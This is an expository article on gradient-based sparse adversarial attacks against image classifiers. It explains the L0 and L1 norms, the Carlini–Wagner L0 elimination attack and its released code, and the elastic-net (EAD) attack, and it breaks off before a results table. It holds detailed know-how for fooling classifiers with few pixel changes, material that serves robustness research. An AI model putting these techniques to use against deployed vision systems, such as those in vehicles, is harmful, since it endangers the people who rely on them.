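# Gradient-based sparse attacks on image classifiers under L0 and L1 constraints

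## The problem of changing as few pixels as possible

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still recognize it. In the best-known case, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a panda a gibbon, with high confidence, after researchers added noise too faint for the eye to notice. That attack changed nearly every pixel by a tiny amount, whereas a sparse attack changes only a handful of pixels, often by a lot. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) gives the example of a few raindrops that reflect sunlight on a stop sign and mislead a self-driving car.

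Sparse attacks are also worth studying because most robustness tests use faint, dense noise, and a model that passes those tests may still fail when a few pixels change completely. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) add in *σ-zero* that a very sparse attack identifies the input values on which a model's decision depends most.

The attacks described here use gradients to find those pixels. The gradient of a model's output with respect to the image gives the rate at which the output changes with each input value. An attacker needs the model's architecture and parameters to compute it, and an attack with that access is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, acknowledge that the black-box setting is more realistic, but defend white-box attacks as a measure of the worst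 case. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also consider the assumption of white-box access realistic, because an attacker without it can train a substitute model, attack that, and transfer the result to the original model.

### What counts as success

A classifier gives each class a score, the logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The class with the highest logit wins. The margin loss is the true class's logit minus the largest of the others:

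m(x) = Z_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of Z_j(x)

Here x is the image, y its true class and Z_j the logit of class j. If a picture of a cat has a logit of 5.1 for "cat", 3.0 for "dog" and less for everything else, its margin is 2.1. The model misclassifies the image when the margin is below zero.

This describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong class t, so the attacker must push Z_t above all the other logits. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker can always get an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

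Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions and found that the worst produced changes three times as large as the best, which was a difference of logits. Losses based on probabilities work less well because their gradients vary too much in size. For one of them, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. An attack that weighs such a loss against the size of the change needs a very large weight on the loss to start changing the image, and that weight is then far too large for the rest of the search.

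### Four ways to measure a change

Write δ for the perturbation, the attacked image minus the original. Four measures of its size are in common use:

- The L0 norm is the number of non-zero entries.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares.
- The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value.

Take a grey image of six pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and three ways to change it.

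| Perturbation δ | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0) | 3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| (0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

By L0 the last row is the smallest change of the three and the middle row the largest. The other three norms all put the middle row first. So L1 can disagree with L0 about which of two perturbations is smaller, even though L1 has a reputation as the sparse norm. (Strictly, L0 is not a norm at all, since doubling a perturbation leaves the count where it was. The name has stuck.)

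### Two problems

An attacker can look for the smallest change that causes an error, or for any change that causes an error within a preset size limit. The benchmark *AttackBench* sorts gradient-based attacks into these two groups.

| | Minimum-norm attack | Fixed-budget attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | minimise ‖δ‖ | maximise L(x + δ) |
| Subject to | m(x + δ) < 0 | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
| And | every value of x + δ in [0, 1] | every value of x + δ in [0, 1] |

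L is any loss that rises as the model does worse, such as the margin loss with its sign reversed, and ε is the budget. For L0, the budget is a whole number, usually written k. *AttackBench* (2024) writes the right-hand column as an equivalent minimisation because its loss has the opposite sign.

The success rate at k is the share of images misclassified with at most k changes. A minimum-norm attack returns a perturbation size for each image, so a single run gives the success rate for every k. A fixed-budget attack gives it for only one k and must be rerun for each other value, but it does no extra computation to shrink a perturbation that already fits the budget.

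Neither problem is easy for gradient descent, even with a well-behaved norm. In the minimum-norm problem, the condition that the model errs is either true or false, so it provides no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace this condition with a loss term and minimise ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where f is a loss that reaches zero when the attack succeeds and c is a weight. In their L2 test on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made needlessly large changes, so they search for the smallest c that works. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) describes a second family of attacks, which drops the weight and moves along the decision boundary, the surface where the margin is zero, to look for the point nearest the original image.

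### Why the count defeats gradient descent

The L0 norm counts the non-zero entries of δ. Reducing an entry from 0.3 to 0.2, or even to 0.001, leaves this count unchanged; it drops by one only when the entry reaches exactly zero. The slope of the count is therefore zero wherever it is defined, so gradient descent on ‖δ‖₀ + c·f(x + δ) follows f alone. Carlini and Wagner conclude that L0 is ill-suited to standard gradient descent. The L1 norm works much better because its slope is +1 or −1 at every non-zero entry, however small, so its pull towards zero never weakens. The pull of the squared L2 norm is proportional to the entry, so it fades as the entry approaches zero.

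If the attacker instead fixes the number of pixels that may change, the difficulty is that the set of allowed changes is not convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If an attacker may change at most one of two pixels, (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) are both allowed, but their midpoint, (0.4, 0.4), changes both pixels and is forbidden. The allowed set is a cross made of the two axes. For 20 pixels out of the 1,024 in a 32 × 32 image, it consists of more than 10⁴¹ flat pieces, one for each choice of pixels, which meet only where some of the changes are zero. The gradient is a fair guide to how much to change the pixels within one piece, but a much poorer guide to which piece to choose. The attack PGD₀ takes gradient steps and projects each one back onto the allowed set. *SegPAR* (2026), a paper on sparse attacks against image segmentation, attributes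 PGD₀'s tendency to end in local optima to this non-convexity.

Sparse attacks also have a problem unrelated to the shape of the set. A gradient predicts the effect of a small step, but these attacks make large changes to individual pixels and may turn a black pixel white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows that the prediction error can then be as large as the local curvature of the margin allows, because there is no small step size to reduce it.

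There is almost certainly no efficient algorithm that finds the exact minimum in every case. Modas and colleagues and Cinà and colleagues both state that exact L0 minimisation is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm able to solve every case in polynomial time would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe have no such algorithm. Cinà and colleagues base the claim on a 1997 paper, which long predates attacks of this kind on image classifiers. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves a result about neural networks themselves. It shows that deciding whether flipping at most k inputs can change a model's output is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, a common type that outputs max(0, z).

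Their proof starts from the vertex cover problem, in which one is given points joined by lines and must choose the fewest points that include at least one end of every line. A small network can express this problem. It has one input pixel per point and, for each line between points u and v, one hidden unit that computes max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v). The predicted class changes only when all the hidden units are zero. To change the class of an all-black image, an attack must therefore light up at least one end of every line. The smallest attack is exactly the smallest vertex cover, so a method that always finds the smallest attack also solves the vertex cover problem.

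Barceló and colleagues proved their theorem only for inputs that are 0 or 1, whereas pixels can also take shades in between. These intermediate shades don't help in this small network, because a line whose two ends both stay black keeps its hidden unit at 1 whatever happens elsewhere. They also show that the problem is easy for a linear classifier with 0/1 inputs, because one can rank the inputs by how much flipping each would lower the score, then flip the top k.

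NP-hardness describes the worst case, and classifiers are not trained to encode vertex cover problems. But it does mean that none of the practical attacks is guaranteed to find the minimum number of pixels. If an attack succeeds with 12 pixels, the true minimum is 12 or fewer, but the result doesn't show how many fewer. If it fails at 12 pixels, the image may be safe or the attack may be weak.

### A linear classifier, and the case for L1

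When the margin is linear in the pixels, the smallest perturbation can be worked out by hand, and much of the field's confidence in L1 comes from this case. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of three pixels plus a constant, with weights 3, 2 and 1, and that it starts at 2.1. Suppose also, for now, that pixel values have no limits. To cross the decision boundary, the attacker has to lower the weighted sum by slightly more than 2.1. The smallest change that does this depends on the norm.

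| Norm to minimise | Cheapest δ | Its size in that norm |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | (−0.7, 0, 0) | 0.7 |
| L2 | (−0.45, −0.3, −0.15) | 0.56 |
| L∞ | (−0.35, −0.35, −0.35) | 0.35 |

All three perturbations lower the margin by 2.1. A unit of change adds the same amount to the L1 norm at any pixel, but it lowers the margin by 3 at the first pixel and by only 2 and 1 at the others, so the L1 solution changes only the first pixel. The squared L2 norm grows with the square of the change at each pixel. A small change to an untouched pixel therefore adds very little to it, and the L2 solution spreads the change across all three pixels in proportion to their weights. The L1 solution has an L1 norm and an L2 norm of 0.7, while the L2 solution has an L1 norm of 0.9 and an L2 norm of 0.56.

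For a linear classifier with weight vector w and margin m, a perturbation δ can lower the margin by at most ‖δ‖₁ times the largest absolute weight. The smallest possible L1 norm is therefore m / max|w_i|, and if one weight is strictly the largest, the only way to reach this minimum is to change that coordinate alone. The smallest L2 norm is m / ‖w‖₂, reached by δ = −m·w / ‖w‖₂², which changes every coordinate with a non-zero weight. Wiyatno and colleagues give a general formula for DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear at each step, and it reduces to the same result for L2.

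In this example the L1 answer also has the smallest possible L0 norm, namely one. Minimizing L1 gives a single, computable answer, while minimizing L0 alone would not single it out, because a change of −2.1 at the third pixel is just as sparse. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image its boundary is often nearly flat, with the gradient of the margin in the role of w. This is the argument for using L1 as a stand-in for L0. It assumes that the boundary stays flat over the whole length of the step and that the chosen pixel can move as far as the formula requires.

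### The box constraint

The second assumption routinely fails because every value of the attacked image must lie between 0 and 1, a restriction called a box constraint. If the first pixel in the example starts at 0.5, it can fall by at most 0.5. This lowers the margin by 1.5 out of the required 2.1, so another pixel must change to lower it by the remaining 0.6.

Limits on pixel values constrain sparse attacks much more than dense ones. Suppose an attacker needs to lower a linear margin by 30 and can change 3,072 input values, each between 0 and 1 and with a weight of 1. Spreading the change evenly alters each value by about 0.01, which is a problem only for values already at the edge of the range. Concentrating it on 20 values means changing each by 1.5, which is more than the whole range. Modas and colleagues make the same point about real networks. Clipping out-of-range values after computing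 the perturbation has a minor effect on dense perturbations but can ruin sparse ones, as they found with an L1 version of DeepFool.

The box constraint also makes it non-trivial to minimize the number of changed pixels. Without it, a large enough change to any one pixel with a non-zero weight would fool a linear classifier.

Carlini and Wagner describe three ways to keep the attacked image inside the box. The first clips the image after every gradient step, which is simple but interferes with optimisers that use momentum. The second puts the clipping inside the loss, but a value that moves outside the box then has zero gradient and may stay there. The third writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimises w instead. With the better loss functions, the choice among the three made only a modest difference in their L2 tests. For sparse attacks, it matters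 more whether the method accounts for the box while choosing pixels or only afterwards.

### Pixels and features

A colour pixel has three values, or features, one each for red, green and blue. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels and 3,072 features. The L0 norm means the number of changed pixels in some papers and the number of changed features in others.

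An attack that changes 24 features of an RGB image may change anywhere from 8 pixels, with all three channels changed in each, to 24 pixels, with one channel changed in each. Any change to 8 pixels involves at most 24 features, and any 24 features lie in at most 24 pixels. A perfect attack would therefore succeed within 24 features at least as often as within 8 pixels, and at most as often as within 24 pixels. These bounds are wide, and real attacks, being imperfect, may not satisfy them. The feature and pixel counts are always equal only on grey images, where each pixel has a single feature.

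Researchers have disagreed since the first sparse attacks about whether to count changed pixels or changed colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its colours changes, and say they do not find it meaningful to let an attacker alter one colour of a pixel and not the others. JSMA, an earlier greedy attack, counts each colour separately, so they compared their attack with it under both rules. Cinà and colleagues let every attack in their tests change the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image independently. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* limits the number of pixels changed and lets the attacker set all three colours of a chosen pixel freely.

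The mismatch between features and pixels can distort a comparison even within one paper. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests σ-zero, the attack of Cinà and colleagues, which minimises the number of changed features, but scores it by whether its result stays within k pixels. The objective of σ-zero doesn't favour putting three changes into one pixel over scattering them, so the score penalises the attack for failing at something it wasn't designed to do. The score is still reasonable for an evaluator who cares about pixels, but a poor result under it is weak evidence that σ-zero is poor at minimising features. Counts from different papers also shouldn't be ranked without checking whether they measure features or pixels.

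### The approaches and what divides them

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so every gradient-based attack has to replace part of the problem. Carlini and Wagner solve an L2 problem, exclude the pixel that contributes least, and repeat until the attack fails. The elastic-net attack, EAD, penalizes the L1 norm instead of the count. SparseFool, by Modas and colleagues, also uses L1 but approximates the decision boundary by a plane, which makes the smallest change easy to compute. L1-APGD follows the gradient inside an L1 ball of fixed size. PGD₀ and its successor Sparse-PGD fix the number of pixels that may change and project onto the resulting set, even though it is non-convex. σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth approximation that has a usable gradient.

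The first dispute is whether a perturbation with a small L1 norm also changes few pixels, given the box constraint on pixel values and the curvature of real networks. The second is practical: which method best balances the number of changed pixels, the success rate and the computation, usually counted in queries (forward or backward passes through the model). The third and most awkward is whether gradients find the right pixels at all. In the experiments of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a random search that uses no gradients fools some models on more images than Sparse-PGD does.

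## Removing pixels one at a time: the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack repeatedly solves an L2 problem instead of optimising the pixel count directly. After each successful solve, it permanently restores the least useful pixel to its original value, and it stops when the L2 attack can no longer succeed.

### The inner L2 attack

The L2 attack is targeted. For a target class t, it minimises

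‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The first term is the squared distance from the original image x. The second measures how far the target class's logit is below the largest other logit. The constant κ sets how far the target logit must exceed all others before the second term stops decreasing. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0, so f reaches zero as soon as the target logit equals the largest other logit.

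Optimising w keeps every pixel inside the box, but how strongly a pixel responds to w then depends on its brightness. A small change in w changes a pixel of value x by 2x(1 − x) times that amount. This factor is one half for mid-grey and almost zero for black or white, so a pixel that starts out black barely moves at first.

If c is larger than necessary, the first steps follow the direction in which f falls fastest and ignore the distance term, and the search may never recover. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the smallest c that worked gave a solution within 5% of the best found at any c 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

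In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner searched for this value with 20 steps of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of the optimiser Adam. Repeating that for every eliminated pixel would take a lot of computation. The L0 attack instead starts c at about 10⁻⁴ and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds, so the final c should be within a factor of two of the smallest value that works. If c passes about 10¹⁰ without success, the attack stops.

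### The elimination loop

1. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels, which at first means every pixel.
2. If it fails, stop and return the last successful image.
3. If it succeeds, compute the gradient g of f at the attacked image and score each allowed pixel i by g_i·δ_i.
4. Freeze the lowest-scoring pixel at its original value and go back to step 1, starting from the image just found.

In the score, g_i is the change in f per unit of change in pixel i, and δ_i is how much that pixel has changed. Their product estimates how much of the reduction in f came from that pixel. Carlini and Wagner also tried simply freezing the pixel that had changed least, but this left 1.5 times as many changed pixels as using the score.

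Starting each round from the previous solution saves most of the computation, because freezing one more pixel usually changes the best L2 solution only slightly.

### A worked example with four pixels

In a simple example, a grey image has four pixels, and f is linear and starts at 2.9. Brightening any pixel lowers f, but no pixel value can exceed 1.

| Pixel | Starting value | Room to rise | Slope of f | L2 change δ | Reduction in f |
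|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −8 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −3 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The four reductions add up to 2.9, so the L2 attack succeeds. The L0 attack then freezes pixel 4, which contributed least. The L2 solution on the other three pixels changes them by 0.10, 0.50 and 0.30, for reductions of 0.8, 1.5 and 0.6, so the L0 attack freezes pixel 3 next. The L2 attack still succeeds on pixels 1 and 2, with changes of 0.10 and 0.70. The L0 attack then freezes pixel 1, but changing pixel 2 alone can lower f by at most 2.25, so the L2 attack fails and the final answer is the solution that changes pixels 1 and 2.

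Ranking by change alone would have frozen pixel 1 first, because it moved by only 0.10. It moved so little because it was nearly white to begin with, and that small change lowered f by 0.8. Without pixel 1, the other three can succeed together but no two of them can, so the attack ends with three pixels instead of two. (That this is also a ratio of 1.5 is a coincidence.)

If f is linear and no pixel reaches the edge of its range, the two rules always agree, because the L2 solution changes each pixel in proportion to f's gradient at that pixel. The gradient improves the ranking only when f is nonlinear or some pixels reach the edge of their range, and both are common with real images.

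The table lists the reductions as positive numbers, but g_i·δ_i is negative for every useful pixel, because g is the gradient of a loss that the attack is lowering. Carlini and Wagner's formula picks the pixel with the smallest g_i·δ_i. Taken literally, it would freeze pixel 2, the most useful of the four, and the attack would fail in the next round. Their explanation shows that they meant to freeze the pixel that reduces the loss least, so this looks like a sign error.

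### What the released code does

The code that accompanies the paper (Carlini, 2016, *l0_attack.py*) avoids the sign problem by multiplying the absolute change by the absolute gradient. For colour images, it sums the changes in the three channels before taking the absolute value, so opposite changes can cancel. If a pixel's red value rises by 0.3, its green value falls by 0.3 and its blue is unchanged, the sum is zero and the pixel looks unimportant however much it matters.

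The code also removes pixels in groups. With n changed pixels, each round freezes up to 0.3·√n of them, rounded up, in order of score. A round ends early if it freezes a pixel with a score above 0.01. For 784 changed pixels, the full size of an MNIST image, the limit is nine per round, and it falls to one when eleven or fewer remain. Without early stops, going from 784 pixels to about 16 would take about 140 rounds, compared with 768 if pixels were removed one at a time.

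The choice of threshold can matter a lot in practice. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0*, adapted the attack for audio as well as images. He writes in the code comments that the 0.01 rule removes just one sample at a time, which he calls "not feasible for speech". He replaced that threshold with half the largest score in the round and allowed up to half of the changed values to be frozen per round.

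A less visible difference is that Carlini's code takes the gradient of the whole objective, including the distance term, with respect to w. It computes this gradient at the first image where the attack succeeds. By then the logit loss is normally exactly zero and has no slope, so only the gradient of the distance term remains. For a grey pixel the score becomes 4δ²x′(1 − x′), which contains no information about the model.

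This can rank pixels badly. A pixel that the attack has moved from 0.5 to 0.999 scores about 0.001, while one moved from 0.5 to 0.7 scores 0.034. The attack therefore removes the 0.999 pixel before the other, even though it has changed far more. It is unclear whether the 2016 results, or the 1.5-fold advantage of the gradient-based score, came from this version of the code. Anyone using the code as a baseline should probably check its scoring first.

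The default settings are also looser than the paper's description. The weight c starts at 10⁻³ and never decreases between rounds, and each L2 run stops at its first success instead of continuing to shrink the distance. Failed rounds take the most steps, because the code keeps doubling c up to 2 million and runs 1,000 gradient steps at each value. A failed round that starts with c near 1 takes about 21,000 steps, or 42,000 queries, only to confirm that the previous image was the final answer.

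### The 2016 results

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared it with JSMA, the saliency-map attack, which starts with no changed pixels and repeatedly adds the pair of pixels with the best predicted effect. The table gives the mean number of changes. The ranges for JSMA cover two variants, one using gradients of the logits and the other using gradients of the probabilities.

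| Target class | MNIST, L0 attack | MNIST, JSMA | CIFAR-10, L0 attack | CIFAR-10, JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 8.5 | 17–20 | 5.9 | 20–25 |
| Random | 16 | 45–56 | 13 | 58–110 |
| Hardest | 33 | 100–180 | 24 | 150–240 |

The L0 attack succeeded on every image, but Carlini and Wagner counted a success however many pixels had changed. The first round can change any pixel in the image, so the L0 attack succeeds whenever the L2 attack does. The pixel counts are therefore more informative than the success rate. They were at most half of JSMA's, and usually much lower.

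The mean of 5.9 for the easiest target on CIFAR-10 somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because the model was only 80% accurate and images it already misclassified needed no changes. Excluding those images would raise the mean to roughly 7.4.

On ImageNet, the attack changed an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels (about 0.05%) when any wrong class counted as success, 410 (about 0.5%) for an average target, and 5,200 (about 6%) for the class the model gave the lowest probability. The first two are smaller shares than the 2% needed for a random target on MNIST, but the last is hard to call sparse. JSMA scored zero on ImageNet only because it could not run, since examining every pair of colour values would have taken about 2³⁶ operations per step.

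The paper's main purpose was to break defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it did so mostly by making the logits about 100 times larger. The probabilities are then so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. A loss on the logits avoids this problem, and the L0 attack again succeeded on every image, changing 19 pixels instead of 16 on MNIST and 15 instead of 13 on CIFAR-10.

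The attack was 2 to 10 times slower than Carlini and Wagner's optimised version of JSMA, but took no more than a few minutes per image. They did not give exact times because they had written only some of the attacks to run on many images at once.

### Later measurements

In *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018) reran the released code with its default settings on newly trained networks of the same design. It again succeeded on every image on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also noticed that the changed pixels tend to be isolated and to take extreme values, which makes them easy to repair. Filling in suspicious pixels from their surroundings restored the correct class for 87.3% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. Part of the reason may be that the code accepts an image once the target class leads by 0.01 logits, then eliminates pixels until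 it fails, so undoing even one or two changes may be enough to reverse the result.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, got much less favourable results for the L0 attack. They ran several attacks on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, using a different network and a different implementation of the L0 attack, from the CleverHans library.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
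|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 87.9% | 100% |
| Mean changed pixels | 46.04 | 16.55 |
| Median changed pixels | 44 | 11 |
| Time per image | 300 s | 283 s |

The attacker in these tests needed only to reach any wrong class, which should be easier than reaching a random target, yet the MNIST mean is almost three times the 2016 figure. The failures are even more surprising, because a loop that starts with every pixel allowed should fail only if its first L2 run fails. That run presumably failed on about one digit in eight. Zuo and colleagues had perfect success rates, so the network or the implementation seems a more likely cause than the idea of eliminating pixels. Either way, results for "the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack" depend heavily on whose code produced them.

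Other methods did better on the same networks. SparseFool changed an average of 19.44 pixels on MNIST, taking 2.5 seconds per image, and 16.10 on CIFAR-10, taking 1 second. CornerSearch, a black-box attack by Croce and Hein that tests single-pixel changes and then samples combinations of the best ones, needed a median of 2 pixels on CIFAR-10, against 11 for elimination. It succeeded on 99.56% of the images, so a few easy cases can't explain the gap. In that experiment, at least, elimination usually changed many more pixels than necessary.

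### Why elimination stops too early

Carlini and Wagner describe the final set of pixels as minimal but possibly not minimum, meaning that no pixel can be removed from it without the attack failing, but a smaller set may exist. Strictly speaking, the attack doesn't guarantee that the set is minimal, because it stops the first time a removal fails, without trying to remove any of the other pixels.

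A two-pixel example shows how the attack can freeze the wrong pixel. Suppose f starts at 1.95 and must fall to 0. Pixel A has a slope of −2 and can rise by 1, and pixel B has a slope of −3 and can rise by 0.5. The L2 solution raises A by 0.3 and B by 0.45, which lowers f by 0.6 and 1.35 respectively. The attack freezes A because its reduction is smaller. But B alone can lower f by at most 1.5, so the next L2 step fails and the attack returns the two-pixel solution, although raising A alone by 0.975 would have succeeded.

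Trying each remaining pixel after a failure would catch this case, but it would also add many more failing rounds, which are the slow ones. The released code has a coarser version of the same problem, because if it fails after freezing two pixels at once, it doesn't go back to try freezing just one.

The attack also never unfreezes a pixel. JSMA has the opposite weakness, because it keeps every pixel it adds. The comparison suggests that wrongly excluding a pixel does less harm, at least early on, when hundreds of others can take its place. Near the end, few substitutes remain. If the best pair of pixels for an image includes one that the attack froze in round 20, the attack cannot find that pair in any later round.

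The more basic difficulty is that the L2 solution is dense. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed a mean distance of 1.76 for a random target, or about 0.06 per pixel if spread evenly over the image. The early rounds therefore rank pixels by the effect of small changes, while the final image changes a few pixels by most of their range. A pixel that has little effect when changed by 0.06 may have a large effect when changed by 0.9, but the attack may remove it before trying the larger change. Solving and scoring again after every removal helps, since later rankings come from sparser changes, but it can't bring back a pixel that an early ranking excluded. The elastic-net attack instead adds an L1 penalty to the objective, so the optimiser sets most of the changes to zero.

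## Penalising the L1 norm: the elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, keep the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and add one term to its objective. For an original image x₀ and a target class t, their elastic-net attack minimises

c · f(x) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², where δ = x − x₀ and every value of x lies in [0, 1]

Here f is the Carlini–Wagner logit loss for class t, and c is its weight. The squared L2 term discourages large changes to single values, and the L1 term keeps a pixel unchanged if changing it would barely reduce the loss. With β = 0, the objective is that of the L2 attack. Statisticians use the same two penalties, called the elastic net, to choose variables in regression.

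The three-pixel linear classifier from earlier, with weights 3, 2 and 1 and a margin of 2.1, shows what β does. Without the box constraint, a pixel with weight w changes by (c·w − β)/2 at the minimum of the objective, or not at all if that number is negative. In the table, c is the smallest value that brings the image to the decision boundary.

| β | c | Sizes of the three changes | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
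| 0 | 0.30 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.53, 0.25, 0 | 0.78 |
| 2.8 | 1.40 | 0.70, 0, 0 | 0.70 |

The first row is the L2 solution and the last is the L1 solution. No pixel is left unchanged until β passes 0.5, but Chen and colleagues used β = 0.001 in most of their experiments. With that value, the third pixel in this example would still change by almost 0.15, about as much as without the L1 term. Their attack nevertheless cut the L1 norm substantially on real networks, partly because of a quirk of the algorithm.

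### Soft-thresholding instead of tanh

The tanh substitution that keeps pixels inside the box in the L2 attack works badly with an L1 term. The slope of |δ| switches sign abruptly at the pixel's original value, so an optimiser that follows the slope steps back and forth across that value and almost never lands on it, leaving a change that may be small but isn't zero. Chen and colleagues found that changing β barely affected the distortion in the tanh version, and that switching from Adam to three other optimisers didn't help.

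They replaced it with the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which handles the L1 term separately from the rest of the objective. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Take a gradient step on c·f(x) + ‖δ‖₂², ignoring the L1 term.
2. Soft-threshold the result: move every value towards its original by β, and reset it to exactly the original if it was within β already.
3. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.

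Suppose a pixel starts at 0.40 and β is 0.01. If a gradient step raises it to 0.45, soft-thresholding reduces it to 0.44. If the step raises it only to 0.405, soft-thresholding returns it to exactly 0.40. Ordinary gradient descent would keep the extra 0.005, and ten such steps would add up to 0.05. Soft-thresholding removes each of these small changes before the next step, so they never accumulate. It also returns a pixel at 0.44 to 0.40 within about four iterations if the loss gradient for that pixel falls to zero.

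Clipping at the end introduces no error in this case. The L1 norm and the box constraint both apply to each value separately, and the paper's supplement shows that shrinking and then clipping gives the exact minimiser, within the box, of the L1 penalty plus half the squared distance to the proposed image.

### The threshold ignores the step size

In the textbook algorithm, the second step shrinks each value by αβ, where α is the step size and β is the weight of the penalty. The gradient step scales the loss gradient by α, so the penalty needs the same scaling. Chen and colleagues shrink by β instead. Their supplement contains a proof that this is optimal, but the proof derives the shrinkage without the factor α, then applies it after a gradient step of size α. That is correct only when α is 1, and they started at 0.01. The AdverTorch library's code, in a copy on the package host Gemfury,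 also subtracts β, so the error isn't just a misprint in the formula.

A changed pixel settles where α times the slope of the rest of the objective equals β, so the effective L1 weight is β/α. At α = 0.01, that is 100 times β. The effective weight also grows during the run, because α shrinks while the threshold stays fixed. In Torchattacks, another attack library, the step size after k of K iterations is the initial step size times √(1 − k/K). With β = 0.001 and an initial step size of 0.01, the effective L1 weight is 0.1 at the start, 0.14 halfway through and 1 when 1% of the iterations remain.

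This may well help the attack, because a weak penalty early on lets it reach the target class and a strong one later removes pixels that contribute little. But it also makes β hard to interpret. Halving the step size doubles the effective penalty, so a value of β that works well in one implementation may work poorly in another.

It also undermines the comparison with tanh. The tanh version minimises the objective as written, with an L1 weight of β, while soft-thresholding applies at least 100 times as much. These are the mean L1 norms for a random target class:

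| β | MNIST, tanh | MNIST, soft-threshold | CIFAR-10, tanh | CIFAR-10, soft-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.46 | 22.63 | 13.62 | 13.39 |
| 0.0001 | 23.11 | 20.98 | 13.64 | 10.40 |
| 0.001 | 22.42 | 17.40 | 13.35 | 8.18 |
| 0.01 | 22.27 | 13.56 | 11.51 | 8.11 |

At β = 0.01, soft-thresholding gives an L1 norm 39% lower than tanh on MNIST and 30% lower on CIFAR-10. A fairer comparison is between tanh at β = 0.01 and soft-thresholding at β = 0.0001, whose effective weight starts at 0.01, and this reduces the gaps to 6% and 10%. Most of tanh's apparent failure therefore seems to come from a much weaker penalty. Soft-thresholding is still the better choice for a sparse attack because it produces exact zeros, which the L1 norm doesn't measure.

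### Momentum, the search over c and the final choice

The version that Chen and colleagues ran adds momentum. It takes the gradient at a point y slightly ahead of the current image:

y⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + k/(k + 3) · (x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾)

The factor k/(k + 3) rises from 0 at k = 0 to 0.5 at k = 3 and 0.97 at k = 100. On convex problems, this choice of factor gives the best possible convergence rate for a method that uses only gradients. The guarantee doesn't apply here because a network's loss isn't convex.

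The attack needs a binary search for c, as the L2 attack does. It tries nine values, starting at 0.001, and runs 1,000 iterations for each. That comes to 9,000 gradients per image, or about 18,000 queries.

Every iteration that reaches the target class yields a candidate, and Chen and colleagues consider two rules for choosing among them. The elastic-net rule takes the candidate with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², using the stated β without the hundredfold boost, and the L1 rule takes the one with the smallest L1 norm. At β = 0.001, the L1 term would make up less than 1% of the elastic-net sum for a typical Carlini–Wagner L2 example on MNIST, about 8% on CIFAR-10 and roughly a third on ImageNet. So on MNIST, the elastic-net rule in effect picks the candidate with the smallest L2 norm.

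### The 2017 results

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, against networks of Carlini and Wagner's design, and 100 from ImageNet, against Inception-v3. The table gives mean perturbation norms for a random target class with β = 0.001. All three methods succeeded every time.

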